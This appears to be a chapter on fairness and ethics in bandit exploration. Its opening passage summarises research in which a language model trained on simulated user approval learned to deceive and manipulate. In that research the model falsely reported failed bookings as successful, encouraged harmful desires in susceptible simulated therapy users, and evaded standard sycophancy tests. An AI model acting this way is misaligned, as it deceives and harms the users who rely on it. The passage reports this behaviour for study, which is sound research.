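A user's approval is a proxy for the quality of a language model's response, and the response can influence the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on simulated approval to see what it would learn. They started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3. Other language models simulated the users and rated its responses, and each round of training made highly rated behaviour more likely.

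Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage simulated therapy users to act on harmful desires. It also learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because they could not see the error and gave better ratings if the model did not mention one. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

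The training explored only through random variation in the model's responses. Williams and colleagues expect that better exploration would make manipulation more effective. If the score comes from a person's approval, the exploratory bonuses described earlier may help training find rare responses, including some that mislead people.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and learned to discourage users from booking.

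No real people took part in these experiments, and the models were small even for 2024. Later research has measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users, in other models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes results from a 2025 benchmark called ELEPHANT. The responses of 11 models protected the user's self-image an average of 45 percentage points more often than human responses did. In 48 per cent of moral conflicts, the models supported whichever side the user took.

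A common explanation for sycophancy is that people reward agreement when they compare responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that some forms of sycophancy grow stronger with training on human preferences. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this explanation at Meta and found only weak support for it. They counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification, since agreeing with a correct claim is helpful.

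In the three large collections of human comparisons they examined, people preferred the more agreeable response more often, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The preference also depended on whom the researchers had asked, and how. For mistaken moral claims, visitors to a public website who voted between two responses favored the more agreeable one by 23.4 points. In a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable response to such claims.

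Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of inappropriate agreement. When they trained a small model using an automated judge, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher if they told the judge to emphasize values such as empathy and supportiveness than if they told it to play them down. They had chosen values that seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models.

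Information about a user, such as a profile, can make a model agree when it should not, even without training on that user's approval. This effect does not show that the model is trying to win approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used prepared questions from synthetic users, so their study does not test Williams and colleagues' fear that continued training on real users' ratings would teach a model to target the most susceptible people.

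### Better signals and models of what users are doing

One remedy for misleading responses is to measure something closer to value, such as the ratings people give after using what they chose. But even honest ratings can mislead. In *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, Schmit and Riquelme (2017) show why, using a model where people combine a site's scores with private knowledge of their tastes.

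Suppose a site lists two hotels that are worth 0.6 and 0.5 to an ordinary guest. For each hotel, one guest in five has a private reason, such as its location, to value it 1 point higher. If the better hotel has a slightly higher score, it attracts everyone except the guests who have a reason to like only the other one, and its average rating is 0.84. The worse hotel gets only guests who especially like it, so its average is 1.5 and it soon overtakes the better one. It then attracts ordinary guests too, and its average falls.

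The two scores end up almost equal. About a quarter of all guests then choose the wrong hotel for them, however many ratings the site collects. Schmit and Riquelme prove that regret in such cases grows in proportion to the number of users, even if the scores come from a UCB rule. The UCB bonus shrinks as ratings accumulate, but the bias in the averages remains.

Schmit and Riquelme suggest asking guests how the hotel compared with what they expected. A guest expects the site's score plus the value of their private reason, so subtracting the expectation from the experience removes the private reason. Adding the site's score back gives an unbiased estimate of the hotel's quality. If tastes vary enough, plain averages of these estimates are enough to keep regret logarithmic, because people with unusual tastes try the less popular hotels anyway. The method assumes that people take the scores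 at face value and can report their expectations accurately, which they did not test. It also does not work for clicks or viewing time.

For language models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend collecting comparisons from more representative groups of people and giving more weight to cases where agreement would be wrong. Someone must then decide which claims need correcting. Their automated grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92 per cent of test examples, but disputed moral questions may have no agreed answer.

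People can still steer the learner even when their responses are measured better. Colella and colleagues propose that learners anticipate this by modelling what the user is trying to achieve. In their task, the algorithm could then use an exaggerated height to infer where the participant wants it to search. But a learner that expects exaggeration will misinterpret honest answers, and users may change their strategy once they notice how it interprets their responses.

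Cen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with signals that seem harder to fake. If a platform finds that people use likes strategically, it may instead track how long they pause on each post, but once people learn this, they change how they scroll. The researchers propose designing the algorithm so that users have no reason to steer it and can count on some minimum benefit from responding naturally. In the film example, the platform could let the user choose a feed that is mostly horror with an occasional comedy. The user could then click on a good comedy without the feed becoming half comedies. This works only if the platform can find out why people steer the algorithm and is willing to give them what they want, which may be less time on the platform.

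## Who bears the cost of exploration?

A learner can keep its regret low by concentrating losses on a few people, even if it accurately measures what people value. In a clinical trial, each round is a different patient, so those who receive an inferior treatment lose and later patients gain. Total regret is the sum of the losses, so it doesn't depend on who bears them.

Suppose the best treatment succeeds half the time, and 95 of 100 patients get it while the other five get one that succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time. The average chance of success is 0.475, only 0.025 below the best possible, even though those five have almost no chance. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean, which economists call Nash social welfare. For T patients, the geometric mean is the T-th root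 of the product of their chances. Here it is 0.5^0.95 × 0.001^0.05 = 0.366, which is 0.134 below the best possible.

The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so doubling one patient's chance from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent raises the mean as much as doubling another's from 25 to 50 per cent.

### Expected reward before the draw

Write mₜ for the expected reward of person t before the draw, that is, before chance has settled which option the learner will choose for them. It averages over the learner's random choices and over the results of earlier patients. Then

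Nash regret = μ⋆ − (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T)^(1/T)

p-mean regret = μ⋆ − ( (1/T) Σₜ mₜ^p )^(1/p).

Both are losses per person. Setting p = 1 gives ordinary regret divided by the number of rounds, and letting p approach 0 gives Nash regret. As p falls further, the people with the lowest expected rewards count for more. In the example, the results are:

| Mean | p | Value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
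| Geometric | 0 | 0.366 | 0.134 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.019 | 0.481 |
| Worst-off person | −∞ | 0.001 | 0.499 |

These figures assume that the five patients were certain to get the inferior treatment, for example because they came first. If the learner had picked five patients at random, each patient's expected reward before the draw would be 0.475, and all four shortfalls would be 0.025. By these measures, a fair lottery removes the unfairness, even though five patients still get the inferior treatment.

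Barman and colleagues consider two alternatives. One takes the geometric mean of actual outcomes, which is zero if a single patient doesn't recover, even if everyone received the best treatment. The other takes the geometric mean of the success rates of the treatments people actually received and averages it over many runs. In the example, the shortfall under this definition would be 0.134 with or without the lottery. They prefer their original definition because it is based on what each person could expect in advance.

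### Where plain UCB fails

Plain UCB can have low average regret but nearly the worst possible Nash regret. In Barman and colleagues' counterexample, the learner uses the bonus √(2 ln T / n) to choose between an option that always succeeds and one that succeeds with probability (2e)^(−T).

With T = 1,000, the learner gives the bad option to 12 patients, so the average regret is about 0.012. But because the bad option almost certainly fails every time, the same 12 places in the queue get it in practically every run. Each patient in those places has an expected reward of at most e^(−1000). These 12 patients alone bring the geometric mean below (e^(−1000))^(12/1000) = e^(−12), or about 0.000006, so the Nash regret is almost 1.

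The failure depends on how rarely the worse treatment works. If it succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, giving it to 12 patients in 1,000 would lower the geometric mean only to about 0.92. If it never worked, giving it to a single patient would lower the mean to 0, and UCB1 is certain to do this if it makes its initial tries in a fixed order. Whether one such patient should outweigh everyone else's good results is a question about the measure as much as the algorithm.

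Barman and colleagues' own algorithm explores at random for a while and then uses a modified bonus, but it requires rewards between 0 and 1. In October 2025, Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, showed that the ordinary UCB bonus is enough after a suitable stretch of random exploration. Their algorithm, Welfarist-UCB, has two phases:

1. The learner goes through all k options in random order, then again in a new random order, and so on. It stops once some option's lower confidence bound is above zero and the learner has tried that option often enough. The required number is larger when the lower bound is smaller.
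2. It follows the UCB rule for everyone else.

In the first phase, everyone has a 1 in k chance of getting the best option, so everyone's expected reward is at least μ⋆/k. By the second phase, the learner has enough data to avoid very bad options. Nash regret is then of order √(k/T) per person, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate.

This protection can require many more people to receive a bad treatment. Suppose a million patients are to receive one of two treatments, with success rates of 50 and 0.1 per cent. If the observed averages stay at the true rates, the published stopping rule ends the random phase after about 7,700 patients, of whom about 3,850 get the bad treatment. Plain UCB would give it to about 109. Even the Nash regret is higher under Welfarist-UCB, at about 0.0027 compared with 0.0003 for plain UCB. The random phase helps here only if the bad treatment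 practically never works. In a trial with 1,000 patients, the random phase would last the whole trial.

The constants in the stopping rule come from a proof, and a designer could probably reduce them. In Sarkar and colleagues' simulations, Welfarist-UCB outperforms other algorithms designed for fairness, but the simulations don't compare it with plain UCB.

### The price of stricter fairness

Stricter fairness can require far more people when there are many options. Write q = −p, so that a larger q gives more weight to the worst-off. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, prove that for any algorithm, some problem has a p-mean regret of at least order

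σ √( k^max(1, q) / T ),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. Up to q = 1 this is the same rate as for ordinary regret. Beyond that, the number of people needed to keep the bound at a given level grows as k^q. With ten options, moving from q = 1 to q = 3 multiplies it by 100.

In the proof, one option is useful, the other k − 1 have an average reward of zero, and the learner doesn't know which is which. At the start it can do no better than pick the useful option with probability 1/k, so a person's expected reward is 1/k of the best possible. Trying a useless option gives the same results whichever option is useful, so the learner gains information only when it tries the useful one. A low chance of picking it therefore also slows learning. Many people face low chances before the learner improves, and these are the rounds that a large q penalizes.

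In the limit where only the worst-off person counts, no algorithm can succeed, because the first person arrives before there are any data and later successes don't change that person's chance of a good outcome.

Welfarist-UCB has a bound of order k^((q+1)/2)/√T, because it keeps everyone at a 1 in k chance until the random phase ends. The 2026 algorithm, UCB-HARE, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors by pairing each risky trial with a safer one. It works as follows:

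1. The learner puts the options in a random order. It tests the second option half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on.
2. It takes people in pairs. One gets the option due for testing. The other gets the "anchor", the option with the highest lower confidence bound, provided that bound is above zero. A fair coin decides who gets which. Until there is an anchor, both get the option due for testing.
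3. Once it has enough data on every option, it switches to the UCB rule.

The anchor is the option a pessimistic learner would choose. The learner must be confident that its average reward is positive, but it need not be the best option. Once there is an anchor, each person has at least a 50% chance of receiving it. Testing a few options intensively finds an anchor sooner than testing all of them equally. In one simulated run with 200 options, only five of which had high rewards, expected reward under UCB-HARE rose in steps as the learner found better anchors. Under Welfarist-UCB, it stayed at about 25 until the random phase ended, although the best option was worth 1,000.

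In other simulations, Sarkar and colleagues used options worth up to 1,000 with noise of standard deviation 20 or less, so a few tries could separate a good option from a poor one. Results in a trial where patients either recover or don't are much noisier, so an anchor would take longer to find.

### What if an option does harm?

All these guarantees assume that no option has a negative average reward. Both of Sarkar's papers defend this assumption by pointing out that clinical trials screen treatments for safety first. The assumption still allows harmful side effects in individual patients, as long as the treatment doesn't harm patients on average.

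Without the assumption that rewards are nonnegative, the measures break down, because the geometric mean has no sensible value when some expected rewards are negative. Pairing also no longer protects people. The proof for UCB-HARE relies on a risky trial being worth at least zero, so that a half chance of the anchor guarantees each person an expected reward of at least half the anchor's value. If the anchor is worth 0.5 and the option under test is worth −1, a coin flip between them gives each person an expected reward of −0.25.

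A designer could make every reward positive by adding a constant to each. This leaves the ordinary shortfall unchanged but changes the Nash shortfall. In the opening example, adding 0.5 to every reward leaves the ordinary shortfall at 0.025 but reduces the Nash shortfall from 0.134 to 0.034. As the constant grows, the Nash shortfall approaches the ordinary one and the extra concern for the worst-off disappears. The zero point therefore has to represent something meaningful, such as how a patient would do without treatment.

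### When one group's data hurt another

So far the disadvantaged people have been those who came at the wrong time, but a learner can also explore more on one group than another. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, give an example in which a navigation service sends drivers over one of two bridges:

| Drivers | Share of all drivers | Bridges they can use |
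|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95% | Top only |
| Most of the minority | 4.75% | Bottom only |
| Rest of the minority | 0.25% | Either |

Suppose the reward is 1 for arriving on time, and one bridge is better by 1/√T, or 0.001 with a million drivers. A LinUCB learner serving everyone soon has far more data on the top bridge. Near the end, the smallest bonuses the theorem allows are about 0.008 for the top bridge and 0.034 for the bottom. The difference between these bonuses is much larger than 0.001, so the learner tends to send drivers with a choice over the bottom bridge. If it served only minority drivers, it would have more data on the bottom bridge and would send them over the top bridge.

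If the top bridge is better, the minority's regret therefore stays below a constant when the learner serves them alone, but grows in proportion to √T when the majority is present. If the bottom bridge is better, the reverse is true. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always come close to the better of the two results, because the bridges are too similar for the data to show which is better.

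The losses in this example are small. Only about 2,500 of a million drivers have a choice, and each can lose at most 0.001, for a total of at most 2.5 late arrivals. The example matters mainly because it shows that more data can make a group worse off even when one policy is best for everybody. A greedy learner largely avoids this harm if users vary enough for it to learn without exploring.

### Dividing the burden

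A group can also gain from another's exploration without sharing the burden. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) studies this with several learners that face the same options. Suppose one clinic runs UCB and a second watches. The second clinic can keep its regret below a constant, like the greedy learner that shares a UCB learner's data in an A/B test. It can do this without seeing the results, just by knowing how often the first clinic uses each treatment, because a good learner eventually uses the best one most.

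Keeping regret below logarithmic growth is harder when the learners serve different types of people, because the second clinic must know both the other learners' results and the types of people they serve. Jung and colleagues show that the clinic can do this if its type of patient is a suitable combination of the types the others serve, so a clinic with unusual patients may have nobody to learn from.

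*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) treats the division of exploration between groups as a bargaining problem. In 1950 John Nash showed that only one solution satisfies four conditions for a fair agreement, and that it maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement.

Suppose group A would lose 30 successes by learning alone and group B would lose 10, but by pooling their data they can learn for a total loss of 20. Total regret is the same however they divide this loss. If A bears x of it, then compared with learning alone, A gains 30 − x and B gains x − 10. The product of these gains is largest at x = 20, where each group gains 10. Group A then bears the whole loss, because it had more to lose without an agreement. Equal shares of 10 would leave B with no gain from cooperating. Dividing the loss this way makes both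 groups better off, but it carries over any disadvantage that A had at the start.

### Envy between users

Some users can do better than others even if exploration makes nobody worse off. Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki (2025), in *Envious Explore and Exploit*, consider people who use a service every day, such as drivers who want a route to work. Conditions change from day to day but stay the same within a day, so drivers who leave later benefit from what earlier drivers found.

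In one example, two drivers choose between two routes, and each route's value on a given day is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The first driver takes route 1. If it is worth at least 0.5, the second driver takes it too, and otherwise tries route 2. The first driver gets 0.5 on average and the second gets 0.625.

Envy is the largest difference between any two users' total rewards. If the same driver always leaves first, envy averages 125 after 1,000 days. If the order is random each day, envy averages about 7 over the same period and grows with the square root of the number of days. Ben-Porat and colleagues also study a service that can influence who arrives first, in which case envy stays below a limit that depends on the number of users and the strength of that influence, but not on the number of days.

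Low envy is a poor goal on its own, however, because the service could eliminate envy by sending both drivers along route 1 every day. The second driver would then lose 0.125 a day, and the first would gain nothing. Ben-Porat and colleagues design an algorithm that keeps envy below a chosen limit in some simple cases. With a limit of 1, it retains almost half of the benefit that shared information can provide over a service with no envy.

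Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, instead require similar people to have similar chances of each option. If p(x) is the probability that a person with features x gets the first of two options, then for any two people

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

A lender following this rule cannot approve everyone just above a threshold and reject everyone just below it, so it has to choose at random near the threshold, even once it knows who is likely to repay. Suppose people have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the advantage of the first option is the score minus 0.5. With L = 5, the chance of getting the first option rises from 0 at a score of 0.4 to 1 at 0.6. The expected loss is only 1/(24L²), or about 0.0017 per person, because the learner makes the wrong choice only where the two options are nearly equal.

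The random choices also provide data, so a greedy learner can work well when people's features vary continuously. But the learner only has to give similar people similar chances under its current policy. That policy changes as the learner gains data, so it may treat someone who arrives early very differently from a similar person who arrives later.

### When attention itself can harm

A system that explores can also burden people by contacting them when they would rather be left alone. *Signed Exposure* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) studies this for AI agents that start conversations on a dating platform. It used a survey of 2,499 users to estimate how willing people were to talk to such an agent. Women were less willing than men on average, by 0.3 standard deviations.

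Contacting both groups at the same rate then gives women more unwanted contact. If the platform contacts the most willing 10 per cent of each group, women receive 1.69 times as much unwanted contact per person as men. To equalize unwanted contact, the platform would have to contact women at 70 per cent of the rate for men. Requiring equal contact rates reduces the share of welcome contacts by only 2.3 per cent compared with no constraint, so the main conflict is between two ideas of fairness, equal contact and equal unwanted contact.

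Uncertainty about willingness makes this worse. When the platform contacts only people with high estimated willingness, errors push some unwilling people above the cut-off. When Leshchikova and colleagues doubled the error for women in a simulation, the platform's contact rate for women rose from 62 to 90 per cent of the rate for men, which looks fairer, but women's unwanted contact rose from 0.73 to 1.61 times that of men.

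An optimistic learner contacts some people because its estimates for them are uncertain, even when its best estimate for someone else is higher. The fewer responses someone has given, the more likely they are to get another message.

In simulations of 250 rounds, Leshchikova and colleagues tested a form of Thompson sampling that keeps estimating and equalizing the two groups' unwanted contact. The final ratio of unwanted contact between the groups was 1.03, compared with 1.47 for a learner that equalized contact, and regret was only 2.3 per cent higher than with no constraint. The simulations used survey answers, and people's actual reactions to such messages could differ. Equalizing unwanted contact between groups also doesn't protect the individuals in each group about whom the learner is most uncertain.

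### The case for adding up losses

People who don't know their place in the queue have a reason to prefer the plain sum. Suppose a standard treatment works for 40 per cent of patients, and a trial of alternatives would give the first 10 of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of success and the other 90 a 50 per cent chance. Someone equally likely to be in any place has a 48 per cent chance with the trial and 40 per cent without it. In general, such a person's expected reward is the average of all the mₜ, so the policy with the lowest total regret is also best for them.

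Caution doesn't change this if patients either recover or don't, because only the overall chance of recovery matters. If outcomes differ in severity, a cautious person may accept a lower average outcome to avoid the worst ones. The plain sum of rewards can account for this if each reward measures how much the outcome matters to people.

The geometric mean also favours the trial in this example, at 0.475 against 0.40, but the trial is worse for the worst-off patient, at 0.30 against 0.40. If each person's expected reward were also averaged over their possible places in the queue, all the expected rewards would be equal and every p-mean would give the same answer. The disagreement is therefore about whether to treat a person's place in the queue as a matter of luck, like the learner's random choices.

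This argument works well for a news reader who visits every day, since that reader is sometimes early and sometimes late. It is weaker for a patient who needs treatment once. A patient who arrives on the first day of a trial knows that their chance is 30 per cent. The average of 48 per cent also depends on the trial continuing and later patients benefiting from it. If the trial stops after the tenth patient, everyone who took part had a 30 per cent chance.

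People's places are often not random either. The service experiments only on drivers who can use both bridges. People with rare conditions or unusual tastes are in effect always early, because the learner has few similar people to learn from. A designer can strengthen the argument by assigning risky options by lottery, as UCB-HARE does within each pair, but if the lottery includes only one group, that group still bears the whole burden.

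## Will people go along with exploration, and may it be run on them?

A fair lottery over risky options works only if people accept the option they draw. Patients who join a clinical trial agree to do so, but drivers can ignore the route a navigation app suggests. A driver who makes the trip once wants the route that looks fastest now, because later drivers get the benefit of trying a doubtful one. Users who make several choices in a row may explore a little on their own, but *Bandit Social Leaning Dynamics with Exploration Episodes* reports that this does not solve the problem.

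Kremer, Mansour and Perry asked in 2014 how a learner could persuade such people to explore without paying them. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) extended their approach to noisy results and to almost any learning algorithm. It avoids payments partly because money can attract an unrepresentative group. Payment for joining a medical trial, for example, may appeal more to poorer patients. Money also may not make up for a bad medical outcome.

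### Hiding experiments among good advice

Suppose everyone believes that restaurant A is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.3 to a diner, an average of 0.6, and that restaurant B is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, an average of 0.5. The two values are independent and never change. The first diner chooses A, and a recommendation service learns what A is worth.

If the service publishes this result, the second diner tries B only if A is worth 0.3. If A is worth 0.9, nobody ever tries B, although B has an even chance of being better.

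Now suppose the service keeps the result to itself and sends each diner only a recommendation. It always recommends B to the second diner if A is worth 0.3, and does so with probability x if A is worth 0.9. The diner knows this policy but not which case applies. Choosing B gains 0.2 on average in the first case and loses 0.4 in the second, so following a recommendation for B is rational if

½ × 0.2 > ½ × x × 0.4, which means x < ½.

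The service can therefore get the second diner to try B almost 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it publishes the result. In *Exploration and Persuasion*, Slivkins (2021) proves that no other way of communicating can do better. If v is the higher of A's two possible values, and μ(A) and μ(B) are the averages that people expect beforehand, the limit is

(v − μ(A)) / (v − μ(B)) = (0.9 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75.

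If nobody has tried B yet, the service can recommend it to the third diner. A quarter of the time, A is worth 0.3 and the service has found that B is worth 1, so recommending B gains the diner 0.7. About an eighth of the time, A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 1, so the gain is 0.1. Roughly another quarter of the time, A is worth 0.9 and nobody has tried B, so recommending B loses the diner 0.4 on average. Weighted by how often they occur, the gains come to about 0.19 and the losses to 0.10, so the diner should follow the advice. After three diners, the service knows what both restaurants are worth.

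Real meals vary, so a service needs many more visits to judge a restaurant. Slivkins describes a general scheme for noisy results:

1. The learner recommends the familiar option to an initial group of users.
2. After that, it explores with a small probability ε, letting a bandit algorithm such as UCB1 choose the option.
3. Otherwise, it recommends the option with the highest expected reward, given the results of its exploration.

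Write G for how much better B looks than A on the evidence so far, which is negative if B looks worse. Good advice contributes (1 − ε)·E[G·1{G > 0}] to the expected benefit of following a recommendation for B. At worst, exploration recommends B exactly when it looks inferior, which contributes ε·E[G·1{G < 0}]. The sum must be positive. After the first diner in the example, the two expectations are 0.1 and −0.2, so exploration is safe if ε is below one third. Slivkins also gives a simpler and stricter rule,

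ε < ⅓ · E[G · 1{G > 0}],

which here allows one exploratory recommendation in 30. The expectation never falls as evidence accumulates, so a value of ε that is safe at the start remains safe.

Exploring this rarely slows learning. The scheme's regret, averaged over people's prior beliefs, is at most the size of the initial group plus 1/ε times the bandit algorithm's regret over the exploratory rounds alone. If one recommendation in 30 is exploratory, 1/ε is 30. Mansour and colleagues note that the extra regret can grow exponentially with the number of options in some examples.

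The scheme also requires a chance that the familiar option will disappoint. If A could never be worth less than 0.55, no result from A would make B look better than A, and no rational diner would try B. Slivkins proves that no recommendation policy of this kind can get anyone to try B unless some possible run of results favours it.

### What users must believe and not know

The basic method makes strong assumptions. Users must have the same prior beliefs about the options, and the learner must know these beliefs. Users must also understand the policy, trust the company to follow it and choose whichever option has the highest expected reward. Slivkins acknowledges that real people may dislike risk, object to being singled out for exploration or refuse advice given without supporting evidence.

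*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) removes the need for shared beliefs by relying on users' uncertainty about their place in the queue. It uses algorithms with low "swap regret", which means that switching everyone who was recommended B to A, or to any other option, would have improved their average result only slightly. A user who could be any of these people therefore has little reason to switch.

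Users may have a rough idea of their place, but with a million users, the range of places each considers possible must be wider than about 1,000. Each user must also believe that every option has a reasonable chance of being the best and that rewards change slowly. The guarantee is approximate, so a user might still gain a little by ignoring the advice.

Another approach is to show people evidence. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing each user the choices and results of some earlier users, whom the system selects in advance. Different groups see different records, so some have reason to try options that others would avoid. This requires weaker assumptions about how people reason, but the system still has to withhold part of the record.

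The basic scheme can fail when users have outside information. In *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026) consider a system in which each user has an even chance of having seen all earlier results, and the system doesn't know which users have. If the familiar option has turned out well, the informed users will refuse to try the other one, so the system cannot make any exploratory recommendation that every user would rationally follow. In one such problem, Chakarov and colleagues show that the system can still learn if it sends more general messages and accepts that users will respond in different ways. In another, regret grows in proportion to the number of users under every policy. Drivers listen to traffic reports and diners talk to friends, so a real service can rarely be sure that it knows more than its users.

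### When users want different things

Some users may never have a reason to try an option, however much the system learns. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents*, give an example with two equally common types of user and two equally likely states of the world:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, type X | 3 | 4 |
| State 1, type Y | 2 | 0 |
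| State 2, type X | 2 | 0 |
| State 2, type Y | 3 | 4 |

At first, everyone prefers A, which is worth 2.5 on average, to B, which is worth 2. If the system can see that the first user is of type X, it can infer from a reward of 3 that the world is in state 1. It can then recommend B to type X and A to type Y, for an average reward of 3.

If the system cannot see users' types, it never learns the state. A reward of 3 could come from type X in state 1 or type Y in state 2, and these are equally likely. Both types therefore always choose A and earn an average reward of 2.5.

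Variety among users can thus help or hurt exploration. If every user were of type X, the first reward would reveal the state. Mixing in type Y hides the state unless the system can tell the users apart. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when it can, adding types never reduces what the system can explore, because one type's results may give another type a reason to try something new. The system can eventually explore as much if users report their types only after receiving a recommendation, but learning takes much longer.

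### Advice that does not sacrifice the user

A user can rationally follow a recommendation that the service knows is probably bad. Mansour and colleagues regard their method as fair because nobody expects to do worse by using it than by ignoring it. But users base that expectation only on what they know themselves. In the restaurant example, the service sometimes sends the second diner to B, worth 0.5 on average, when it knows that A is worth 0.9.

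Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, argue that users could see such advice as a betrayal of trust. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must use everything they know in their client's interest. Taken strictly, this duty would make the learner greedy. Bahar and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee that leaves some room to explore. The learner may choose a recommendation by lottery, as long as the lottery's expected reward, given everything the learner knows, is at least that of the option the user would choose without the service.

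In their example, three options have fixed but unknown values. The default is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 0 to 30, the second option any from 0 to 20 and the third any from 0 to 10. The averages are 15, 10 and 5. The learner first recommends the default, and what it can do next depends on the result:

- If the default is worth 5 or less, the learner can try both of the others.
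- If it is worth 8, the learner can recommend the second option with a probability of 60 per cent and the third with 40 per cent, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.
- If it is worth more than 10, the learner must stop exploring.

Finding a better option lets the learner explore more. Suppose the default is worth 8, the second option turns out to be worth 14, and the third is expected to be worth 5. The learner can then recommend the third with a probability of up to two thirds, and the second otherwise, because following the recommendation is still worth at least 8 on average (⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 14 = 8).

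The guarantee lowers the average only slightly in this example. With many users, a learner free to try everything would average about 17.5 per user, and the best fiduciary learner about 17.3. But the loss can be very large when good options are rare. Suppose the default is always worth 1, and each of 500 other options has a 0.9 per cent chance of being worth 100 and is worth 0 otherwise. There is a 99 per cent chance that at least one is worth 100. The fiduciary learner can't try any of them, because each is worth only 0.9 on average, less than the default.

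A lottery can still send someone to an option with a lower expected reward than the default. Bahar and colleagues study a stricter rule, under which the learner may recommend only options that are at least as good as the default on current evidence. If the default is worth 8, this rule allows the second option but not the third. An optimistic learner follows neither rule, because its bonus can favour an option with a lower expected reward.

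### Research ethics without a research project

Even if users would rationally follow the advice, the company may need their permission to experiment on them. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) apply three principles from research ethics to systems that experiment automatically. Respect for persons requires protecting users' autonomy, beneficence requires minimizing their risk, and justice requires distributing risk fairly. Bird and colleagues consider this urgent because it affects services that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare.

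An optimistic learner can conflict with all three principles. Users usually don't know which recommendations are exploratory, so they can't refuse them. The learner accounts for harm only if its reward measures it, and a navigation app's reward may leave out accidents if it measures only travel time. The bonus may also expose unusual users to more of the risk.

Bandit algorithms are also harder to oversee than ordinary A/B tests. In an A/B test, someone designs the versions and decides how long the test will run, so a review board could examine the plan. After each result, a bandit algorithm changes who gets which option, so a board would have to review the rule for making those changes, including which options the algorithm may try and when it must stop.

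The three principles come from the Belmont Report, which a US commission wrote in the late 1970s. Meyer (2018), in *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers*, explains why the federal rules based on the report rarely cover companies. Those rules apply to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and they define research as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. An experiment that a company runs only to improve its own service counts as "quality improvement", even if it does the same things to people as research would. Meyer warns that applying the rules to companies could lead them to label more experiments as quality improvement and publish less.

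Asking everyone for consent is often impractical. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning system that chooses how social networks respond to suspected abuse. The researchers could not predict whom the system would act on, so they would have had to ask either every user or each suspect at the moment of action. They also feared that people would behave differently if they knew about the study, and that volunteers would not be typical users. They relied on the networks' permission instead, which protects the networks' interests better than the users'.

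Users could also choose which version of a service they get. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) examines such choices as an alternative to random assignment. Choosing gives people more control, but those who choose a new version may differ from those who don't, which makes comparisons between the versions less reliable.

### Does an optimism bonus reflect real uncertainty?

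Clinical researchers traditionally assign patients to treatments at random only if the relevant experts, as a group, are uncertain which treatment is better. This condition, called equipoise, can hold even if some doctors favor one treatment. Meyer suggests a similar test for companies, under which random assignment is normally unfair only if there is good evidence beforehand that one version is significantly worse.

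An optimistic learner may meet this standard early. At round 100 of the earlier UCB1 example, option B still had about a one in nine chance of being better than option A, so experts could reasonably want more evidence.

But UCB1 continues long after the experts would have stopped. If the averages stay the same, the chance that B is better is only about one in 50 after 25 more tries of B. By round 10,000, the chance is below one in a billion, but UCB1 still tries B occasionally and never stops completely, however strong the evidence.

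An option can also get a large bonus just because nobody has tried it, even if experts don't consider it promising. New treatments normally pass laboratory and safety tests before researchers compare them with standard care, but an algorithm may add an option to its list without any such screening. Successive Elimination comes closer to the clinical standard because it never returns to an option it has dropped. A designer could combine that rule with screening options before they enter the list.

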